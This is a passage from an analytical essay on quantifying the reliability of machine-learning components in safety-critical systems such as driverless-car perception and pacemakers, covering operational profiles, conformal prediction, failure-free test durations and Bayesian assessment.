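Accuracy counts all errors equally, although some are much more dangerous than others. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a traffic light classifier, for which calling a red light green is safety-critical and the reverse is mainly a nuisance. Two classifiers that each make 100 errors on 10,000 images are both 99% accurate. But if the first calls 10 red lights green and 90 green lights red, and the second does the opposite, the second makes nine times as many dangerous errors.

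Accuracy also counts images, whereas a demand is a whole encounter. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the conversion for a system that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew if they approach a restricted area. The pilots are the main safeguard, so the target is lenient: the system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least 6 of them. If misses in different images are independent, the probability of 7 or more misses is

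Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where p is the probability of missing the sign in one image. The system just meets its target when p is 12.4%. Pai sets the limit at 10%, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

So a network that misses one image in ten can be good enough if its misses are independent, but successive images of one sign are no more independent than successive heartbeats in an ICD. If glare spoils either all 12 images of a sign or none of them, a 10% miss rate per image becomes a 10% miss rate per sign, which is 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, and says that engineers can use the formula to set requirements but not to verify that a network meets them.

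Pai argues that assuming independence does no harm when setting requirements. This seems too generous when applied to the limit of 10% per image, since a network can meet that limit and still miss the real target by a factor of 500. Pai also includes a requirement on whole taxi operations, and that is the one that protects the aircraft. Burton's sample requirement for a pedestrian detector also applies to sequences of images. The system must correctly detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any run of N images, accurately enough to avoid a collision, and the developers must set N for their own application.

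Checking the per-image limit already takes a lot of data. Pai calculates that it takes 26,393 independent samples to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9% confidence. Twelve images of one sign aren't twelve independent samples, so most of the samples would have to come from separate encounters.

Average accuracy can also hide poor performance in less common conditions, as in the earlier example of daylight and dusk images. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, measured this with a detector trained on BDD100K, a large public collection of driving images. They counted how many of the labelled people it found under different conditions:

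| Conditions | Labelled people | Found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 22.7% |

The 22.7% comes from only 22 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. None of these percentages gives m, because Herd and colleagues counted people in single images, probably including many who were too far away for a car to need to react yet.

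### Rare situations and random tests

Suppose one encounter in 100,000 involves a person lying in the road, and the detector misses half of them. These misses alone add 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per encounter. That is a third of the 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ allowed with the braking system, and more than 300 times the 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ allowed without it.

A random test set of 100,000 encounters will include one such person on average. The probability that it includes none is

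(1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

Even if the situation comes up, the detector may happen to get it right. The probability that the test records no failure of this kind is about e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%. A developer would need about 300,000 random encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing the situation at least once.

Random tests are not biased against rare situations, though. If there were 100 situations, each as rare as this one and each with a 50% error rate, together they would cause 5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per encounter. A test of 100,000 encounters would record about 50 failures and estimate the total rate fairly well, even though it would miss about 37 of the situations. Missing them becomes a serious problem when the target failure rate is so low that failures in a single situation can exceed it, or when the cars move to a place where one of the missed situations is common.

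### Weighting errors by expected use

A failure rate therefore belongs to a component in a particular use. Software engineers call the distribution of demands in actual use the operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) combines it with an oracle, which is the procedure for deciding whether a failure occurred, and warns that a test whose profile differs from real use can bias the estimate. If pᵢ is the share of encounters in situation i and eᵢ is the probability of failure there, then

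m = Σ pᵢ × eᵢ

A detector might fail in one of 10,000 encounters by day and one of 1,000 at night. For a commuter who has 10% of encounters at night, the average probability of failure per encounter, m, is 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. For a taxi fleet with 60% of its encounters at night, m is 6.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times as high with the same software.

Dong and colleagues apply this idea by dividing the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell, they estimate from data what share of inputs in use will fall there, and they sample inputs to measure how often the network gets them wrong. They then weight each cell's error rate by its share of use and add up the results. In a demonstration with points on a square, they used 62,500 cells. The unweighted average error across the cells was 0.30%, but the weighted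 error was 0.49%, because the mistakes were concentrated near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were common. The ordinary test error was 1.8%.

For images, there are far too many cells to check them all. Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the profile in that smaller space and test a random sample of regions. They assume that the available data represent real use, but note that developers often balance training data across categories instead.

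Dong and colleagues' most doubtful assumption concerns cells that contain no data. They label each of these cells by a majority vote over the network's own answers to random inputs from it. If the network consistently misclassifies a person lying in the road as a tarpaulin, "tarpaulin" is counted as the correct label and the estimated error is close to zero. They acknowledge that the method breaks down in such regions and suggest paying people to label them. Without those labels, the method is weakest where nobody has collected examples, which is where a dangerous fault is most likely to remain. It also covers only classification, so detecting a pedestrian too late or in the wrong place needs a separate assessment.

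Herd and colleagues use broad situations instead, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and record how uncertain the estimate for each one is. Combining these estimates gave the same 65.3% as pooling all the data, apparently because the weights came from the same images, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. In one extreme case, the data contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Simple division would give a detection rate of zero, but their method gives 33%, mostly because of its starting assumption, and marks the estimate as highly uncertain. The method also depends on knowing which situation the car was in. When they deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the estimate for fog rose.

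*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a similar weighting for groups of language models and treats the operational profile itself as uncertain. For driverless cars, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) finds that records that omit details of past failures can lead to optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be conservative. For example, a log that lists only "perception error" doesn't show whether the car failed to detect a child or a traffic cone.

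### When the world differs from the test data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers trained and tested on and the data the system receives in use. In the milder form, the situations are familiar but their shares change, as with the taxi fleet at night. Anyone who knows the new shares can recalculate m. For instance, if 20% of the people in the BDD100K images had been in fog at dawn or dusk, the detector would have found about 57% of people instead of 65%, assuming the 22 examples are typical.

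In the more serious form, the situations are new, so nobody has an eᵢ for them to put into the sum. The National Academies describe a drone that learned to race by reinforcement learning and beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed the learned policy. Its result on the first track was poor evidence of how it would perform on a slightly different one.

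The comparison by Herd and colleagues is recent evidence that perception gets worse in unusual conditions. But it covers only conditions within one benchmark, so it can't show how a detector would perform on roads unlike any in its training data.

A shift can also affect a whole fleet on the same day. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) cites a Reuters report on a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. A number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on because the traffic lights were dark. The company suspended its service for the day, and its remote support staff appear to have been overwhelmed. In the harm-rate equation, d rose and c fell together, so yearly averages of the two would have been misleading.

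### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of possible answers with a known chance of including the right one. It is attractive for safety work because the guarantee holds for any model, even a bad one, and with limited data.

Suppose developers set aside 999 labelled images for calibration and choose an error level, α, of 1%. For each image, they calculate a score that is high when the correct label fits the network's output badly. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold, where n is the number of calibration images. Here the position is 0.99 × 1,000, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. For a new image, the system returns every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. It might return only "pedestrian" for a clear image, but both "pedestrian"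 and "cyclist" for a blurred one.

The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the order of the calibration images and the new image would not change their joint probability. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out this proof, whose conclusion is

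P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is the new input, Y is its correct answer and C(X) is the set that the method returns. The probability is an average over the calibration data and the new input together, so it isn't a promise about any particular kind of input.

The method can meet this average guarantee and still fail every time in a rare situation. At α = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, it could leave out the right answer for every person lying in the road, because such encounters make up only 10⁻⁵ of the total. A guarantee for each individual input would be much more useful, but *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains that no method can provide one without degenerate sets, which in practice can be so large that they rule out almost nothing.

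Small error levels also need a lot of data. If (1 − α)(n + 1) is greater than n, the threshold would have to be higher than every calibration score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the method then returns every possible answer, which is always correct and never helpful. Rearranging the condition gives the minimum for an informative set:

n ≥ 1/α − 1

An error level of 1% needs at least 99 calibration examples, 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ needs about 67,000, and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ needs about 67 million. With only the minimum number of examples, the threshold is the worst score in the calibration data, so one badly blurred image can make all the prediction sets too large to be useful.

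Developers can calibrate separately for each situation they care about, but each situation then needs its own 1/α examples to support an error level of α. The 22 people in fog could support an error level no lower than 1/23, or about 4.3%. Random driving would have to produce almost 7 billion encounters to include 67,000 with people lying in the road.

Exchangeability is also a strong requirement for a car. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that coverage can fail "catastrophically" when the mix of inputs changes, even if the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Successive video frames are also a problem because each resembles the one before. For such data, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee, which subtracts several penalty terms from the promised coverage. If the penalties total only 0.001, the guaranteed limit on the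 error rate rises from a nominal 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻³, nearly 70 times higher.

Even when a prediction set contains the right answer, the car must still decide what to do. If the set is "pedestrian or shadow", the car can brake every time, which turns some misses into false alarms. If the detector never marks a region of the image for classification, a method that works on labels produces no set for that region. The error level in conformal prediction is therefore not m, though the method can be a useful way to signal uncertainty in a component's output.

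### Four kinds of evidence

Since no single measurement provides a trustworthy m, Burton proposes building a safety case from four categories of evidence:

- Direct measurement of the failure rate, on inputs that represent the operating conditions.
- Analysis of the model's weaknesses, including how its errors are distributed and which conditions trigger them.
- Measures during operation, such as checking the camera against radar, with an estimate of the share of errors they catch.
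- Measures during design, such as collecting better training data or restricting where the system may operate.

Developers of a pedestrian detector might first measure the share of encounters it misses. They might then find that the misses come in long runs when parked cars hide people's legs. A check for isolated errors won't catch these, so they add radar and estimate how many of these misses it detects. If it detects too few, they collect more images of half-hidden pedestrians or limit the car's speed beside parked cars, then repeat the measurements.

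This is more convincing than a test score because it links each known weakness to a specific safeguard and requires evidence of how the safeguard affects it. Burton also treats the measured failure rate as only a proxy for the real one, because nobody can fully describe the inputs a car will meet. But the paper gives no rule for how much each piece of evidence should lower the estimate, so two careful assessors could reach very different values of m from the same evidence. Its pedestrian example contains no measured values. Burton admits that inferring a system's actual performance from the evidence takes a "leap of faith" and wants developers to make it as small as possible.

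### When a planner fails

A detector's answer is right or wrong, at least in principle, but a planner often has several good options. If a cyclist is ahead on a narrow road, the planner can wait behind or overtake with plenty of room. A test that compares the planner's path with that of a human driver who overtook will count waiting as a large error. It will also give a good score to a path within 30 centimetres of the human's, even if that difference makes the car's mirror hit the cyclist's elbow.

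The planner's actions also change what it faces next. Suppose it drifts towards the kerb at 5 centimetres a second. In a test on recorded data, each new frame shows the road from where the human driver was, so the drift never accumulates and each error looks negligible. A real car with the same drift that starts a metre from the kerb will hit it after 20 seconds.

Closed-loop simulation addresses this problem. The simulator moves the car according to the planner's output, lets other road users react, and gives the planner the resulting scene. Engineers can then define a failure as a violated safety condition, without needing a single correct path. Dong and colleagues list such conditions for a simulated underwater inspection robot, which must avoid every obstacle it perceives, keep a minimum distance from the equipment it inspects, and dock safely. For a car, they might include avoiding collisions,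 leaving enough room when overtaking, and never entering a junction on red.

The failure rate depends on which conditions the system has to meet. A car that never leaves its garage will never cause a collision, so one condition must be that the car makes progress. A stationary car that another driver hits from behind has been in a collision, but most engineers wouldn't blame its planner. The Waymo cars in San Francisco would pass a test that counted only collisions, but would fail if it also counted blocked roads.

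Planning also complicates the harm-rate equation, because d now depends on the planner as well as the road. A planner that follows other cars too closely creates more emergencies. It might handle 99.99% of them and still cause more harm than a cautious planner that handles 99.9% of far fewer emergencies. Counting violations per hour of simulated driving avoids this problem because it measures d and m together.

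The resulting rate is only as accurate as the simulator. Dong and colleagues require a justification for the simulator's level of realism, enough coverage of different scenarios, and some testing in the real world. If every simulated pedestrian stops at the kerb, a planner with no collisions in a million simulated hours may still be dangerous on a street where children run into the road after a ball.

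## How much failure-free operation a reliability claim needs

Even in a perfectly realistic simulator, a million hours without a collision might not be enough evidence to release a planner. A planner that averages one collision per million hours would still have a 37% chance of completing the run without a collision. A failure-free run supports a claimed failure rate only if a system with a higher rate would probably have failed during the run.

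### The rule of three

If a system fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is exp(−λT). Suppose a developer wants to show that the rate is below some limit λ. A system at or above the limit has at most this chance of a clean run, so the developer picks the T that makes the chance 5%:

exp(−λT) = 0.05

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

By the rule of three, a failure-free run of 3/λ hours gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ. A system with a failure rate of λ or higher would pass this test at most one time in 20. Passing doesn't mean that a particular system has a 95% chance of being acceptable, because that also depends on what the developer knew beforehand. For 99% confidence, the run must last 4.6/λ hours.

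If the developer allows for one failure, the test has to be longer. The chance of seeing at most one failure is exp(−λT) × (1 + λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 4.74/λ.

| Limit to support, per hour | Failure-free hours | Failure-free device-years | Device-years with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 | 54 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 342 | 541 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,420 | 5,410 |
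| 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁸ | 22,800 | 36,100 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,200 | 54,100 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 342,000 | 541,000 |

The fourth row gives the estimated rate of therapy-compromising malfunctions in ACCOLADE DR pacemakers. Supporting that rate with no prior evidence takes roughly 23,000 device-years without such a malfunction.

The test is designed so that a system that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing. A system ten times better has a 74% chance, and a developer who wants a 95% chance needs a system nearly 60 times better than the limit.

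In a public lecture, *Safety-Critical Systems*, Thomas (2017) lists three assumptions behind any such calculation: future inputs will follow the same distribution as the test inputs, the testers detected and recorded every dangerous failure, and nobody changed the software during the test. He says most arguments for reusing software in safety-critical systems fail on all three.

Detecting every failure is hard. When a safety driver takes the wheel, nobody sees whether the car would have hit anything. Automatic safety monitors raise a similar problem, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If a monitor brakes the car and nothing bad happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the model they use.

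### The case against testing before release

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software is supposed to have. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, wrote from NASA with aircraft in mind. Their argument has five premises:

1. Life-critical systems need a failure probability of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours.
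2. Software in use has a failure rate, because its inputs arrive at random even though its faults are fixed.
3. Testers who only observe inputs and outputs must wait about as long as the average time between failures.
4. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten the wait enough.
5. Combining several versions of a program helps only if they fail independently, and testers can't confirm this without another infeasibly long test.

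A target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours means an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, between failures. Ten copies running in parallel would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an older debugging experiment. The program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after programmers removed one bug and 0.00077 after they removed six. A flight system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because it would show up once in 10¹⁴ inputs.

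In the argument about multiple versions, three programs vote on each output. Each program runs once a second and gets one input in a million wrong. If they fail independently, two of them will be wrong together at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If they don't, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour. Suppose joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A tester who ran the system for 100 years would have a 92% chance of seeing none, and might wrongly conclude that the versions failed independently.

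Butler and Finelli thought engineers could either lower the requirement or give up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they liked neither option.

The arithmetic is sound, but the first premise can be challenged because the software may not have to meet the target alone. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing gives too weak a bound for avionics, but questions whether the software needs such a low failure rate. If an emergency braking system catches 99.9% of a pedestrian detector's misses, the rule of three requires the detector to pass 200,000 encounters without a miss instead of 200 million. But someone must show that the braking system catches 99.9% of those particular misses, which raises the question of independence again.

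Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shows that the approach can work. According to Thomas, its software-based primary protection system was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, a rate that engineers could feasibly demonstrate. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3,000 demands without a failure. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives a requirement of 10⁻⁷ for the station's protection system, presumably because that figure covers the software and its backup together.

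Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Developers who only follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk. Ashmore's argument seems right and is compatible with Butler and Finelli's conclusion about the extreme targets.

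### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined reliability growth models, testing, redundancy and good engineering practice in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that each supports only limited claims. Combining them supports stronger claims, but these often still fall several orders of magnitude short of the requirement.

Their best-known result uses Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about λ, called the prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose that the assessor knows nothing and treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ clean hours, the updated belief has the density t₀ exp(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of exp(−λt) over that belief:

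∫ exp(−λt) × t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another year, and a 1 in 11 chance of running for another ten.

A system that has run for some time without failure has even odds of running equally long again without failure. Thomas turns these odds into a rule of thumb that 10ⁿ hours without failure give 50% confidence in a failure rate of at most 10⁻ⁿ per hour. The standard formula gives 63% confidence in that claim.

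Littlewood and Strigini admit that treating all failure rates as equally plausible is unrealistic, so they also try informed priors. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the assessor wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the assessor believed before any testing that the program had a 46% chance of lasting that long, so the 1,000 hours of testing raised the probability by only four percentage points.

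Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that even sympathetic readers said they had set a fixed limit, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They had not, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, applied the rule of three to driverless cars, counting miles instead of hours. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower rate takes

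3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Kalra and Paddock write the formula as n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence and R is the chance of completing one mile without a death, and it gives the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years.

The 275 million miles is a lower bound because it applies only if nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a developer would have to wait for (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. A modest improvement over human drivers also takes a long time to show. If driverless cars really are 20% safer, the significance test in the report requires about 5 billion miles.

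Rates of less severe outcomes take far less driving to demonstrate. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a developer could support a claim to match that rate with 3.9 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock conclude that a few million miles could demonstrate acceptable injury and crash rates, but that test-driving before release can't do the same for deaths.

At 25 miles an hour, human driving has a death rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 18 times the pacemaker rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The two rates measure different harms, but the comparison suggests that "as safe as a human driver" is a considerably weaker target than "as reliable as a pacemaker". Supporting a claim to the pacemaker rate would take 5 billion miles without a failure at the same speed.

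### Gathering the hours after release

Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system. Products on sale don't have this limit. A group of 254,000 active pacemakers logs 2 × 10⁸ hours in about 33 days. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years. (Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).)

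This answers the objection about time, but the evidence arrives after release, when patients or passengers are already exposed to the risk. A month of use across many devices also isn't equivalent to years of use across a few. Testing even a huge sample of new pacemakers for a month would have revealed almost nothing about the battery faults that appeared years later. Software doesn't age like a battery, but a fleet's hours from one month all come from the same season, so even two hundred million hours of driving in a hot July would include no black ice.

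Developers can limit the risk by releasing a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation of a small deployment justifies a somewhat larger one. As a pessimistic illustration, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure a 90% chance of running another t₀/9 hours without one. If each stage adds one-ninth to the accumulated hours, growing from 100,000 hours to 200 million takes about 72 stages, and the chance of completing all of them without a failure is one in 2,000.

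An assessor with good reasons to trust the system would calculate better odds. Staged deployment doesn't by itself make a failure less likely per hour, but it limits how many people are exposed before the first failure.

### Starting from what is already known

The rule of three doesn't use anything the developer knew before the test. A full Bayesian calculation does, but it requires a complete prior, and people rarely know enough to justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial prior belief, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied a new variant to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road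 Testing* (2019).

Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence that a system's dangerous failure rate is at most b = 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Based on the design, she believes with probability θ that the rate is at most ε = 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, one-tenth of b. She has no other opinion about the rate.

The worst case consistent with her belief puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, because a system that barely violates the claim is the hardest one for a test to expose. After T clean hours, her confidence in the claim is at least

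θ exp(−εT) / [θ exp(−εT) + (1 − θ) exp(−bT)]

Solving for the T that brings this to 95% gives:

| Prior belief θ | Clean hours needed | Device-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 × 10⁸ | 24,900 |
| 80% | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 13,200 |
| 90% | 5.5 × 10⁷ | 6,300 |
| 94% | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 1,600 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

An assessor who is 50% confident in the claim before testing needs slightly more testing than the rule of three requires. At 90%, she needs about a quarter as much. At 95%, she needs none, because she already has the confidence the test was meant to establish. The method therefore shows how much the test contributes, but nearly all of the reduction in testing comes from the prior.

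Under this method, a single failure can also reduce the assessor's confidence in the claim to zero. Unless she states a lowest credible failure rate, the worst case can put all of her favourable belief on a rate of practically zero, which one failure would rule out.

Researchers who use the method acknowledge this dependence. Zhao and colleagues say prior knowledge helps substantially if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says the method could make the amount of testing feasible for assessors who are already relatively confident. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that even limited prior knowledge supports useful conservative claims.

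Justifying the 90% is the hard part for a learned component. Dong and colleagues offer their cell-by-cell estimate of a network's error rate as one source of prior knowledge. Such evidence might justify a strong belief in a rate of one error in 1,000 inputs, but it could hardly justify the same belief in a rate of one dangerous failure in 670 million hours. A simpler safety mechanism around the network seems a more promising source of prior knowledge, because engineers can analyse it separately.

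### Simulation and accelerated testing

Developers can also try to collect the hours faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, a test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission takes only 16 days. If the system receives ten inputs a second, the same test takes 1.14 million years. They thought the short test had little practical relevance, since flight control systems receive many inputs a second and slower systems usually need longer to process each one.

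Computers have since become much cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that very long tests on emulators had become feasible, but said that the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the oracle that judges each output. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 36 times Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. But a simulator can only expose failures in situations it represents. Suppose one real hour in 10,000 contains a situation missing from the simulator, and the car fails dangerously in 1% of those hours. These failures alone would occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, 67 times the pacemaker rate.

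Simulation can be very efficient within its range. One technique, importance sampling, runs rare dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then weights the results by their real frequency. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 involves a person lying in the road. A developer can simulate 1,000 such people directly, whereas random sampling would take about 100 million encounters to include that many. If the detector misses 20 of the 1,000, these cases add 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the overall miss rate. This estimate depends on knowing the real frequency and on the detector reacting to simulated people as it would to real ones.

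Accelerated testing has firmer support for hardware than for neural networks. An engineer can age battery cells at a raised temperature for weeks and use measured chemistry to calculate the equivalent number of years in a patient. The calculation holds only for the ageing processes the engineer knows about. No comparable law relates a neural network's performance on simulated images to its performance on a wet street.

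### How pacemakers reach the market without this evidence

Applied strictly, the rule of three would also keep new pacemakers off the market. The main trial of Abbott's Aveir DR, a leadless dual-chamber pacemaker that the FDA approved in 2023, enrolled 300 patients. If every patient had carried the device for a full year without a malfunction, the trial would have supported an upper limit of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ malfunctions per hour. That is 76 times the ACCOLADE rate, so the trial would have had to run for 76 years without a malfunction to match it. Even 1,000 patients followed for two years would provide less than a tenth of the required 23,000 device-years.

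Trials of this size can measure more common problems, such as surgical complications and decision errors. At a rate of three inappropriate shocks per 100 patient-years, for example, 300 people with ICDs would have about nine in a year. Malfunctions that compromise therapy are too rare for these trials to measure, so makers learn their rate only after release.

Much of the confidence at approval has to come from elsewhere. One source is the simplicity of the task, which lets engineers check every branch of the basic pacing loop. Littlewood and Strigini say that such work to prevent and remove bugs is evidence that a program may be perfect, but doesn't support any particular non-zero failure rate. This evidence can still be very valuable, because a program with a 90% chance of containing no dangerous fault has at least a 90% chance of never causing a dangerous failure, however long it runs.

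The physics of the hardware also provides evidence. Engineers know roughly how much current a pacemaker draws and how a battery discharges, and they can test leads by bending them millions of times. Earlier models provide evidence too. The ACCOLADE DR family has accumulated about 1.2 million device-years in the United States, more than 50 times the 23,000 needed for a failure-free test. Much of that record can reasonably count as evidence for a successor that keeps the same battery, circuits and pacing code.

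None of this evidence proves reliability. Neither the physics nor the testing revealed the ACCOLADE battery fault, and the record of an earlier model gave no protection either, since the older INGENIO line also had batteries that developed high impedance. The judgement at approval was roughly right about the average device but badly wrong about some groups of devices.

Pacemaker makers never supplied the statistical proof that critics demand for learned components, and a developer of such components could fairly object to that demand. But a pedestrian detector has much weaker substitutes for that proof, because its task is not simple and nobody can expect it to be perfect. Delseny and colleagues list three kinds of error built into machine learning: the type of model may be unable to represent the right function, the training data are only a sample, and the training algorithm may not find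 the best parameters.

Physics helps establish the reliability of the detector's camera and computer, but not of the network's decisions. Kalra and Paddock make a similar contrast with ordinary car parts. Engineers can test a curtain airbag in a laboratory, over a range of temperatures and impacts, because its operating conditions are easy to define and recreate, unlike the conditions on a public road. Conditions are also easier to define and recreate for a learned component with a narrow task, such as labelling a short heart recording.

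Earlier versions of the same network provide an operating record, and cars can log far more detail than implants. This record is probably the most valuable substitute a learned component has, but its value depends on how much of it still applies after developers retrain the network or the cars move to a new city.

### Carrying evidence to new conditions and new versions

A change in operating conditions can considerably weaken the reliability claim that a good record supports, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 2 × 10⁸ hours without a dangerous failure in a city where fog is present for one hour in 1,000. Only 200,000 of those hours were foggy, so they support an upper limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per foggy hour. If the fleet moves to a city with fog a tenth of the time, fog alone could contribute up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which is 100 times the limit that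 the whole record supported in the first city. The cars may still be safe in fog, but the old record has too few foggy hours to show it.

Thomas would treat all evidence from before a software change as irrelevant unless the developer can prove that the change doesn't affect the probability of failure. Such a proof is sometimes possible for ordinary software, but rarely for a retrained network.

One response is to model the trend across versions. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of data on Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over from the software. A steady decline in disengagements across many updates is some reason to expect that the next version will be at least as good. But disengagements are much more common than serious accidents, and the two may not follow the same trend. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns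 that reliability doesn't always improve from one version to the next, and concludes that each version needs some road testing of its own.

More recent work adapts conservative Bayesian inference to systems that have changed. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use safe operation before a change to argue for safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. A related method combines the previous version's operating record with prior confidence that the software is free of faults, and can strengthen claims about the new version when it has little operating data.

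These methods make the assumption explicit, but an assessor still needs a reason to believe it. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, based on the old record, that a retrained network is ten times better than the claim requires. The earlier table then applies, and the new version still needs 5.5 × 10⁷ failure-free hours for 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving non-stop would need more than six years to log those hours, and 100,000 cars would need about three weeks. A developer with the smaller fleet who retrained every month would replace every version before finishing its test.

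Developers of perception systems can also store the sensor data from past encounters and run the new network on it. A fleet that met one demand an hour for 2 × 10⁸ hours would have 200 million encounters to replay. If the new network handled all of them correctly, and the recordings still represented the roads, the result would be about as informative as driving those hours again.

However, developers also want to train on these recordings, particularly the encounters that were difficult for the old network. A network's success on its own training examples is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones, so the developers would have to keep a large random share of the recordings out of training. Replay is also much less useful for a planner, because a planner's actions affect the situations it faces next.

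## The road record of driverless cars as a test case

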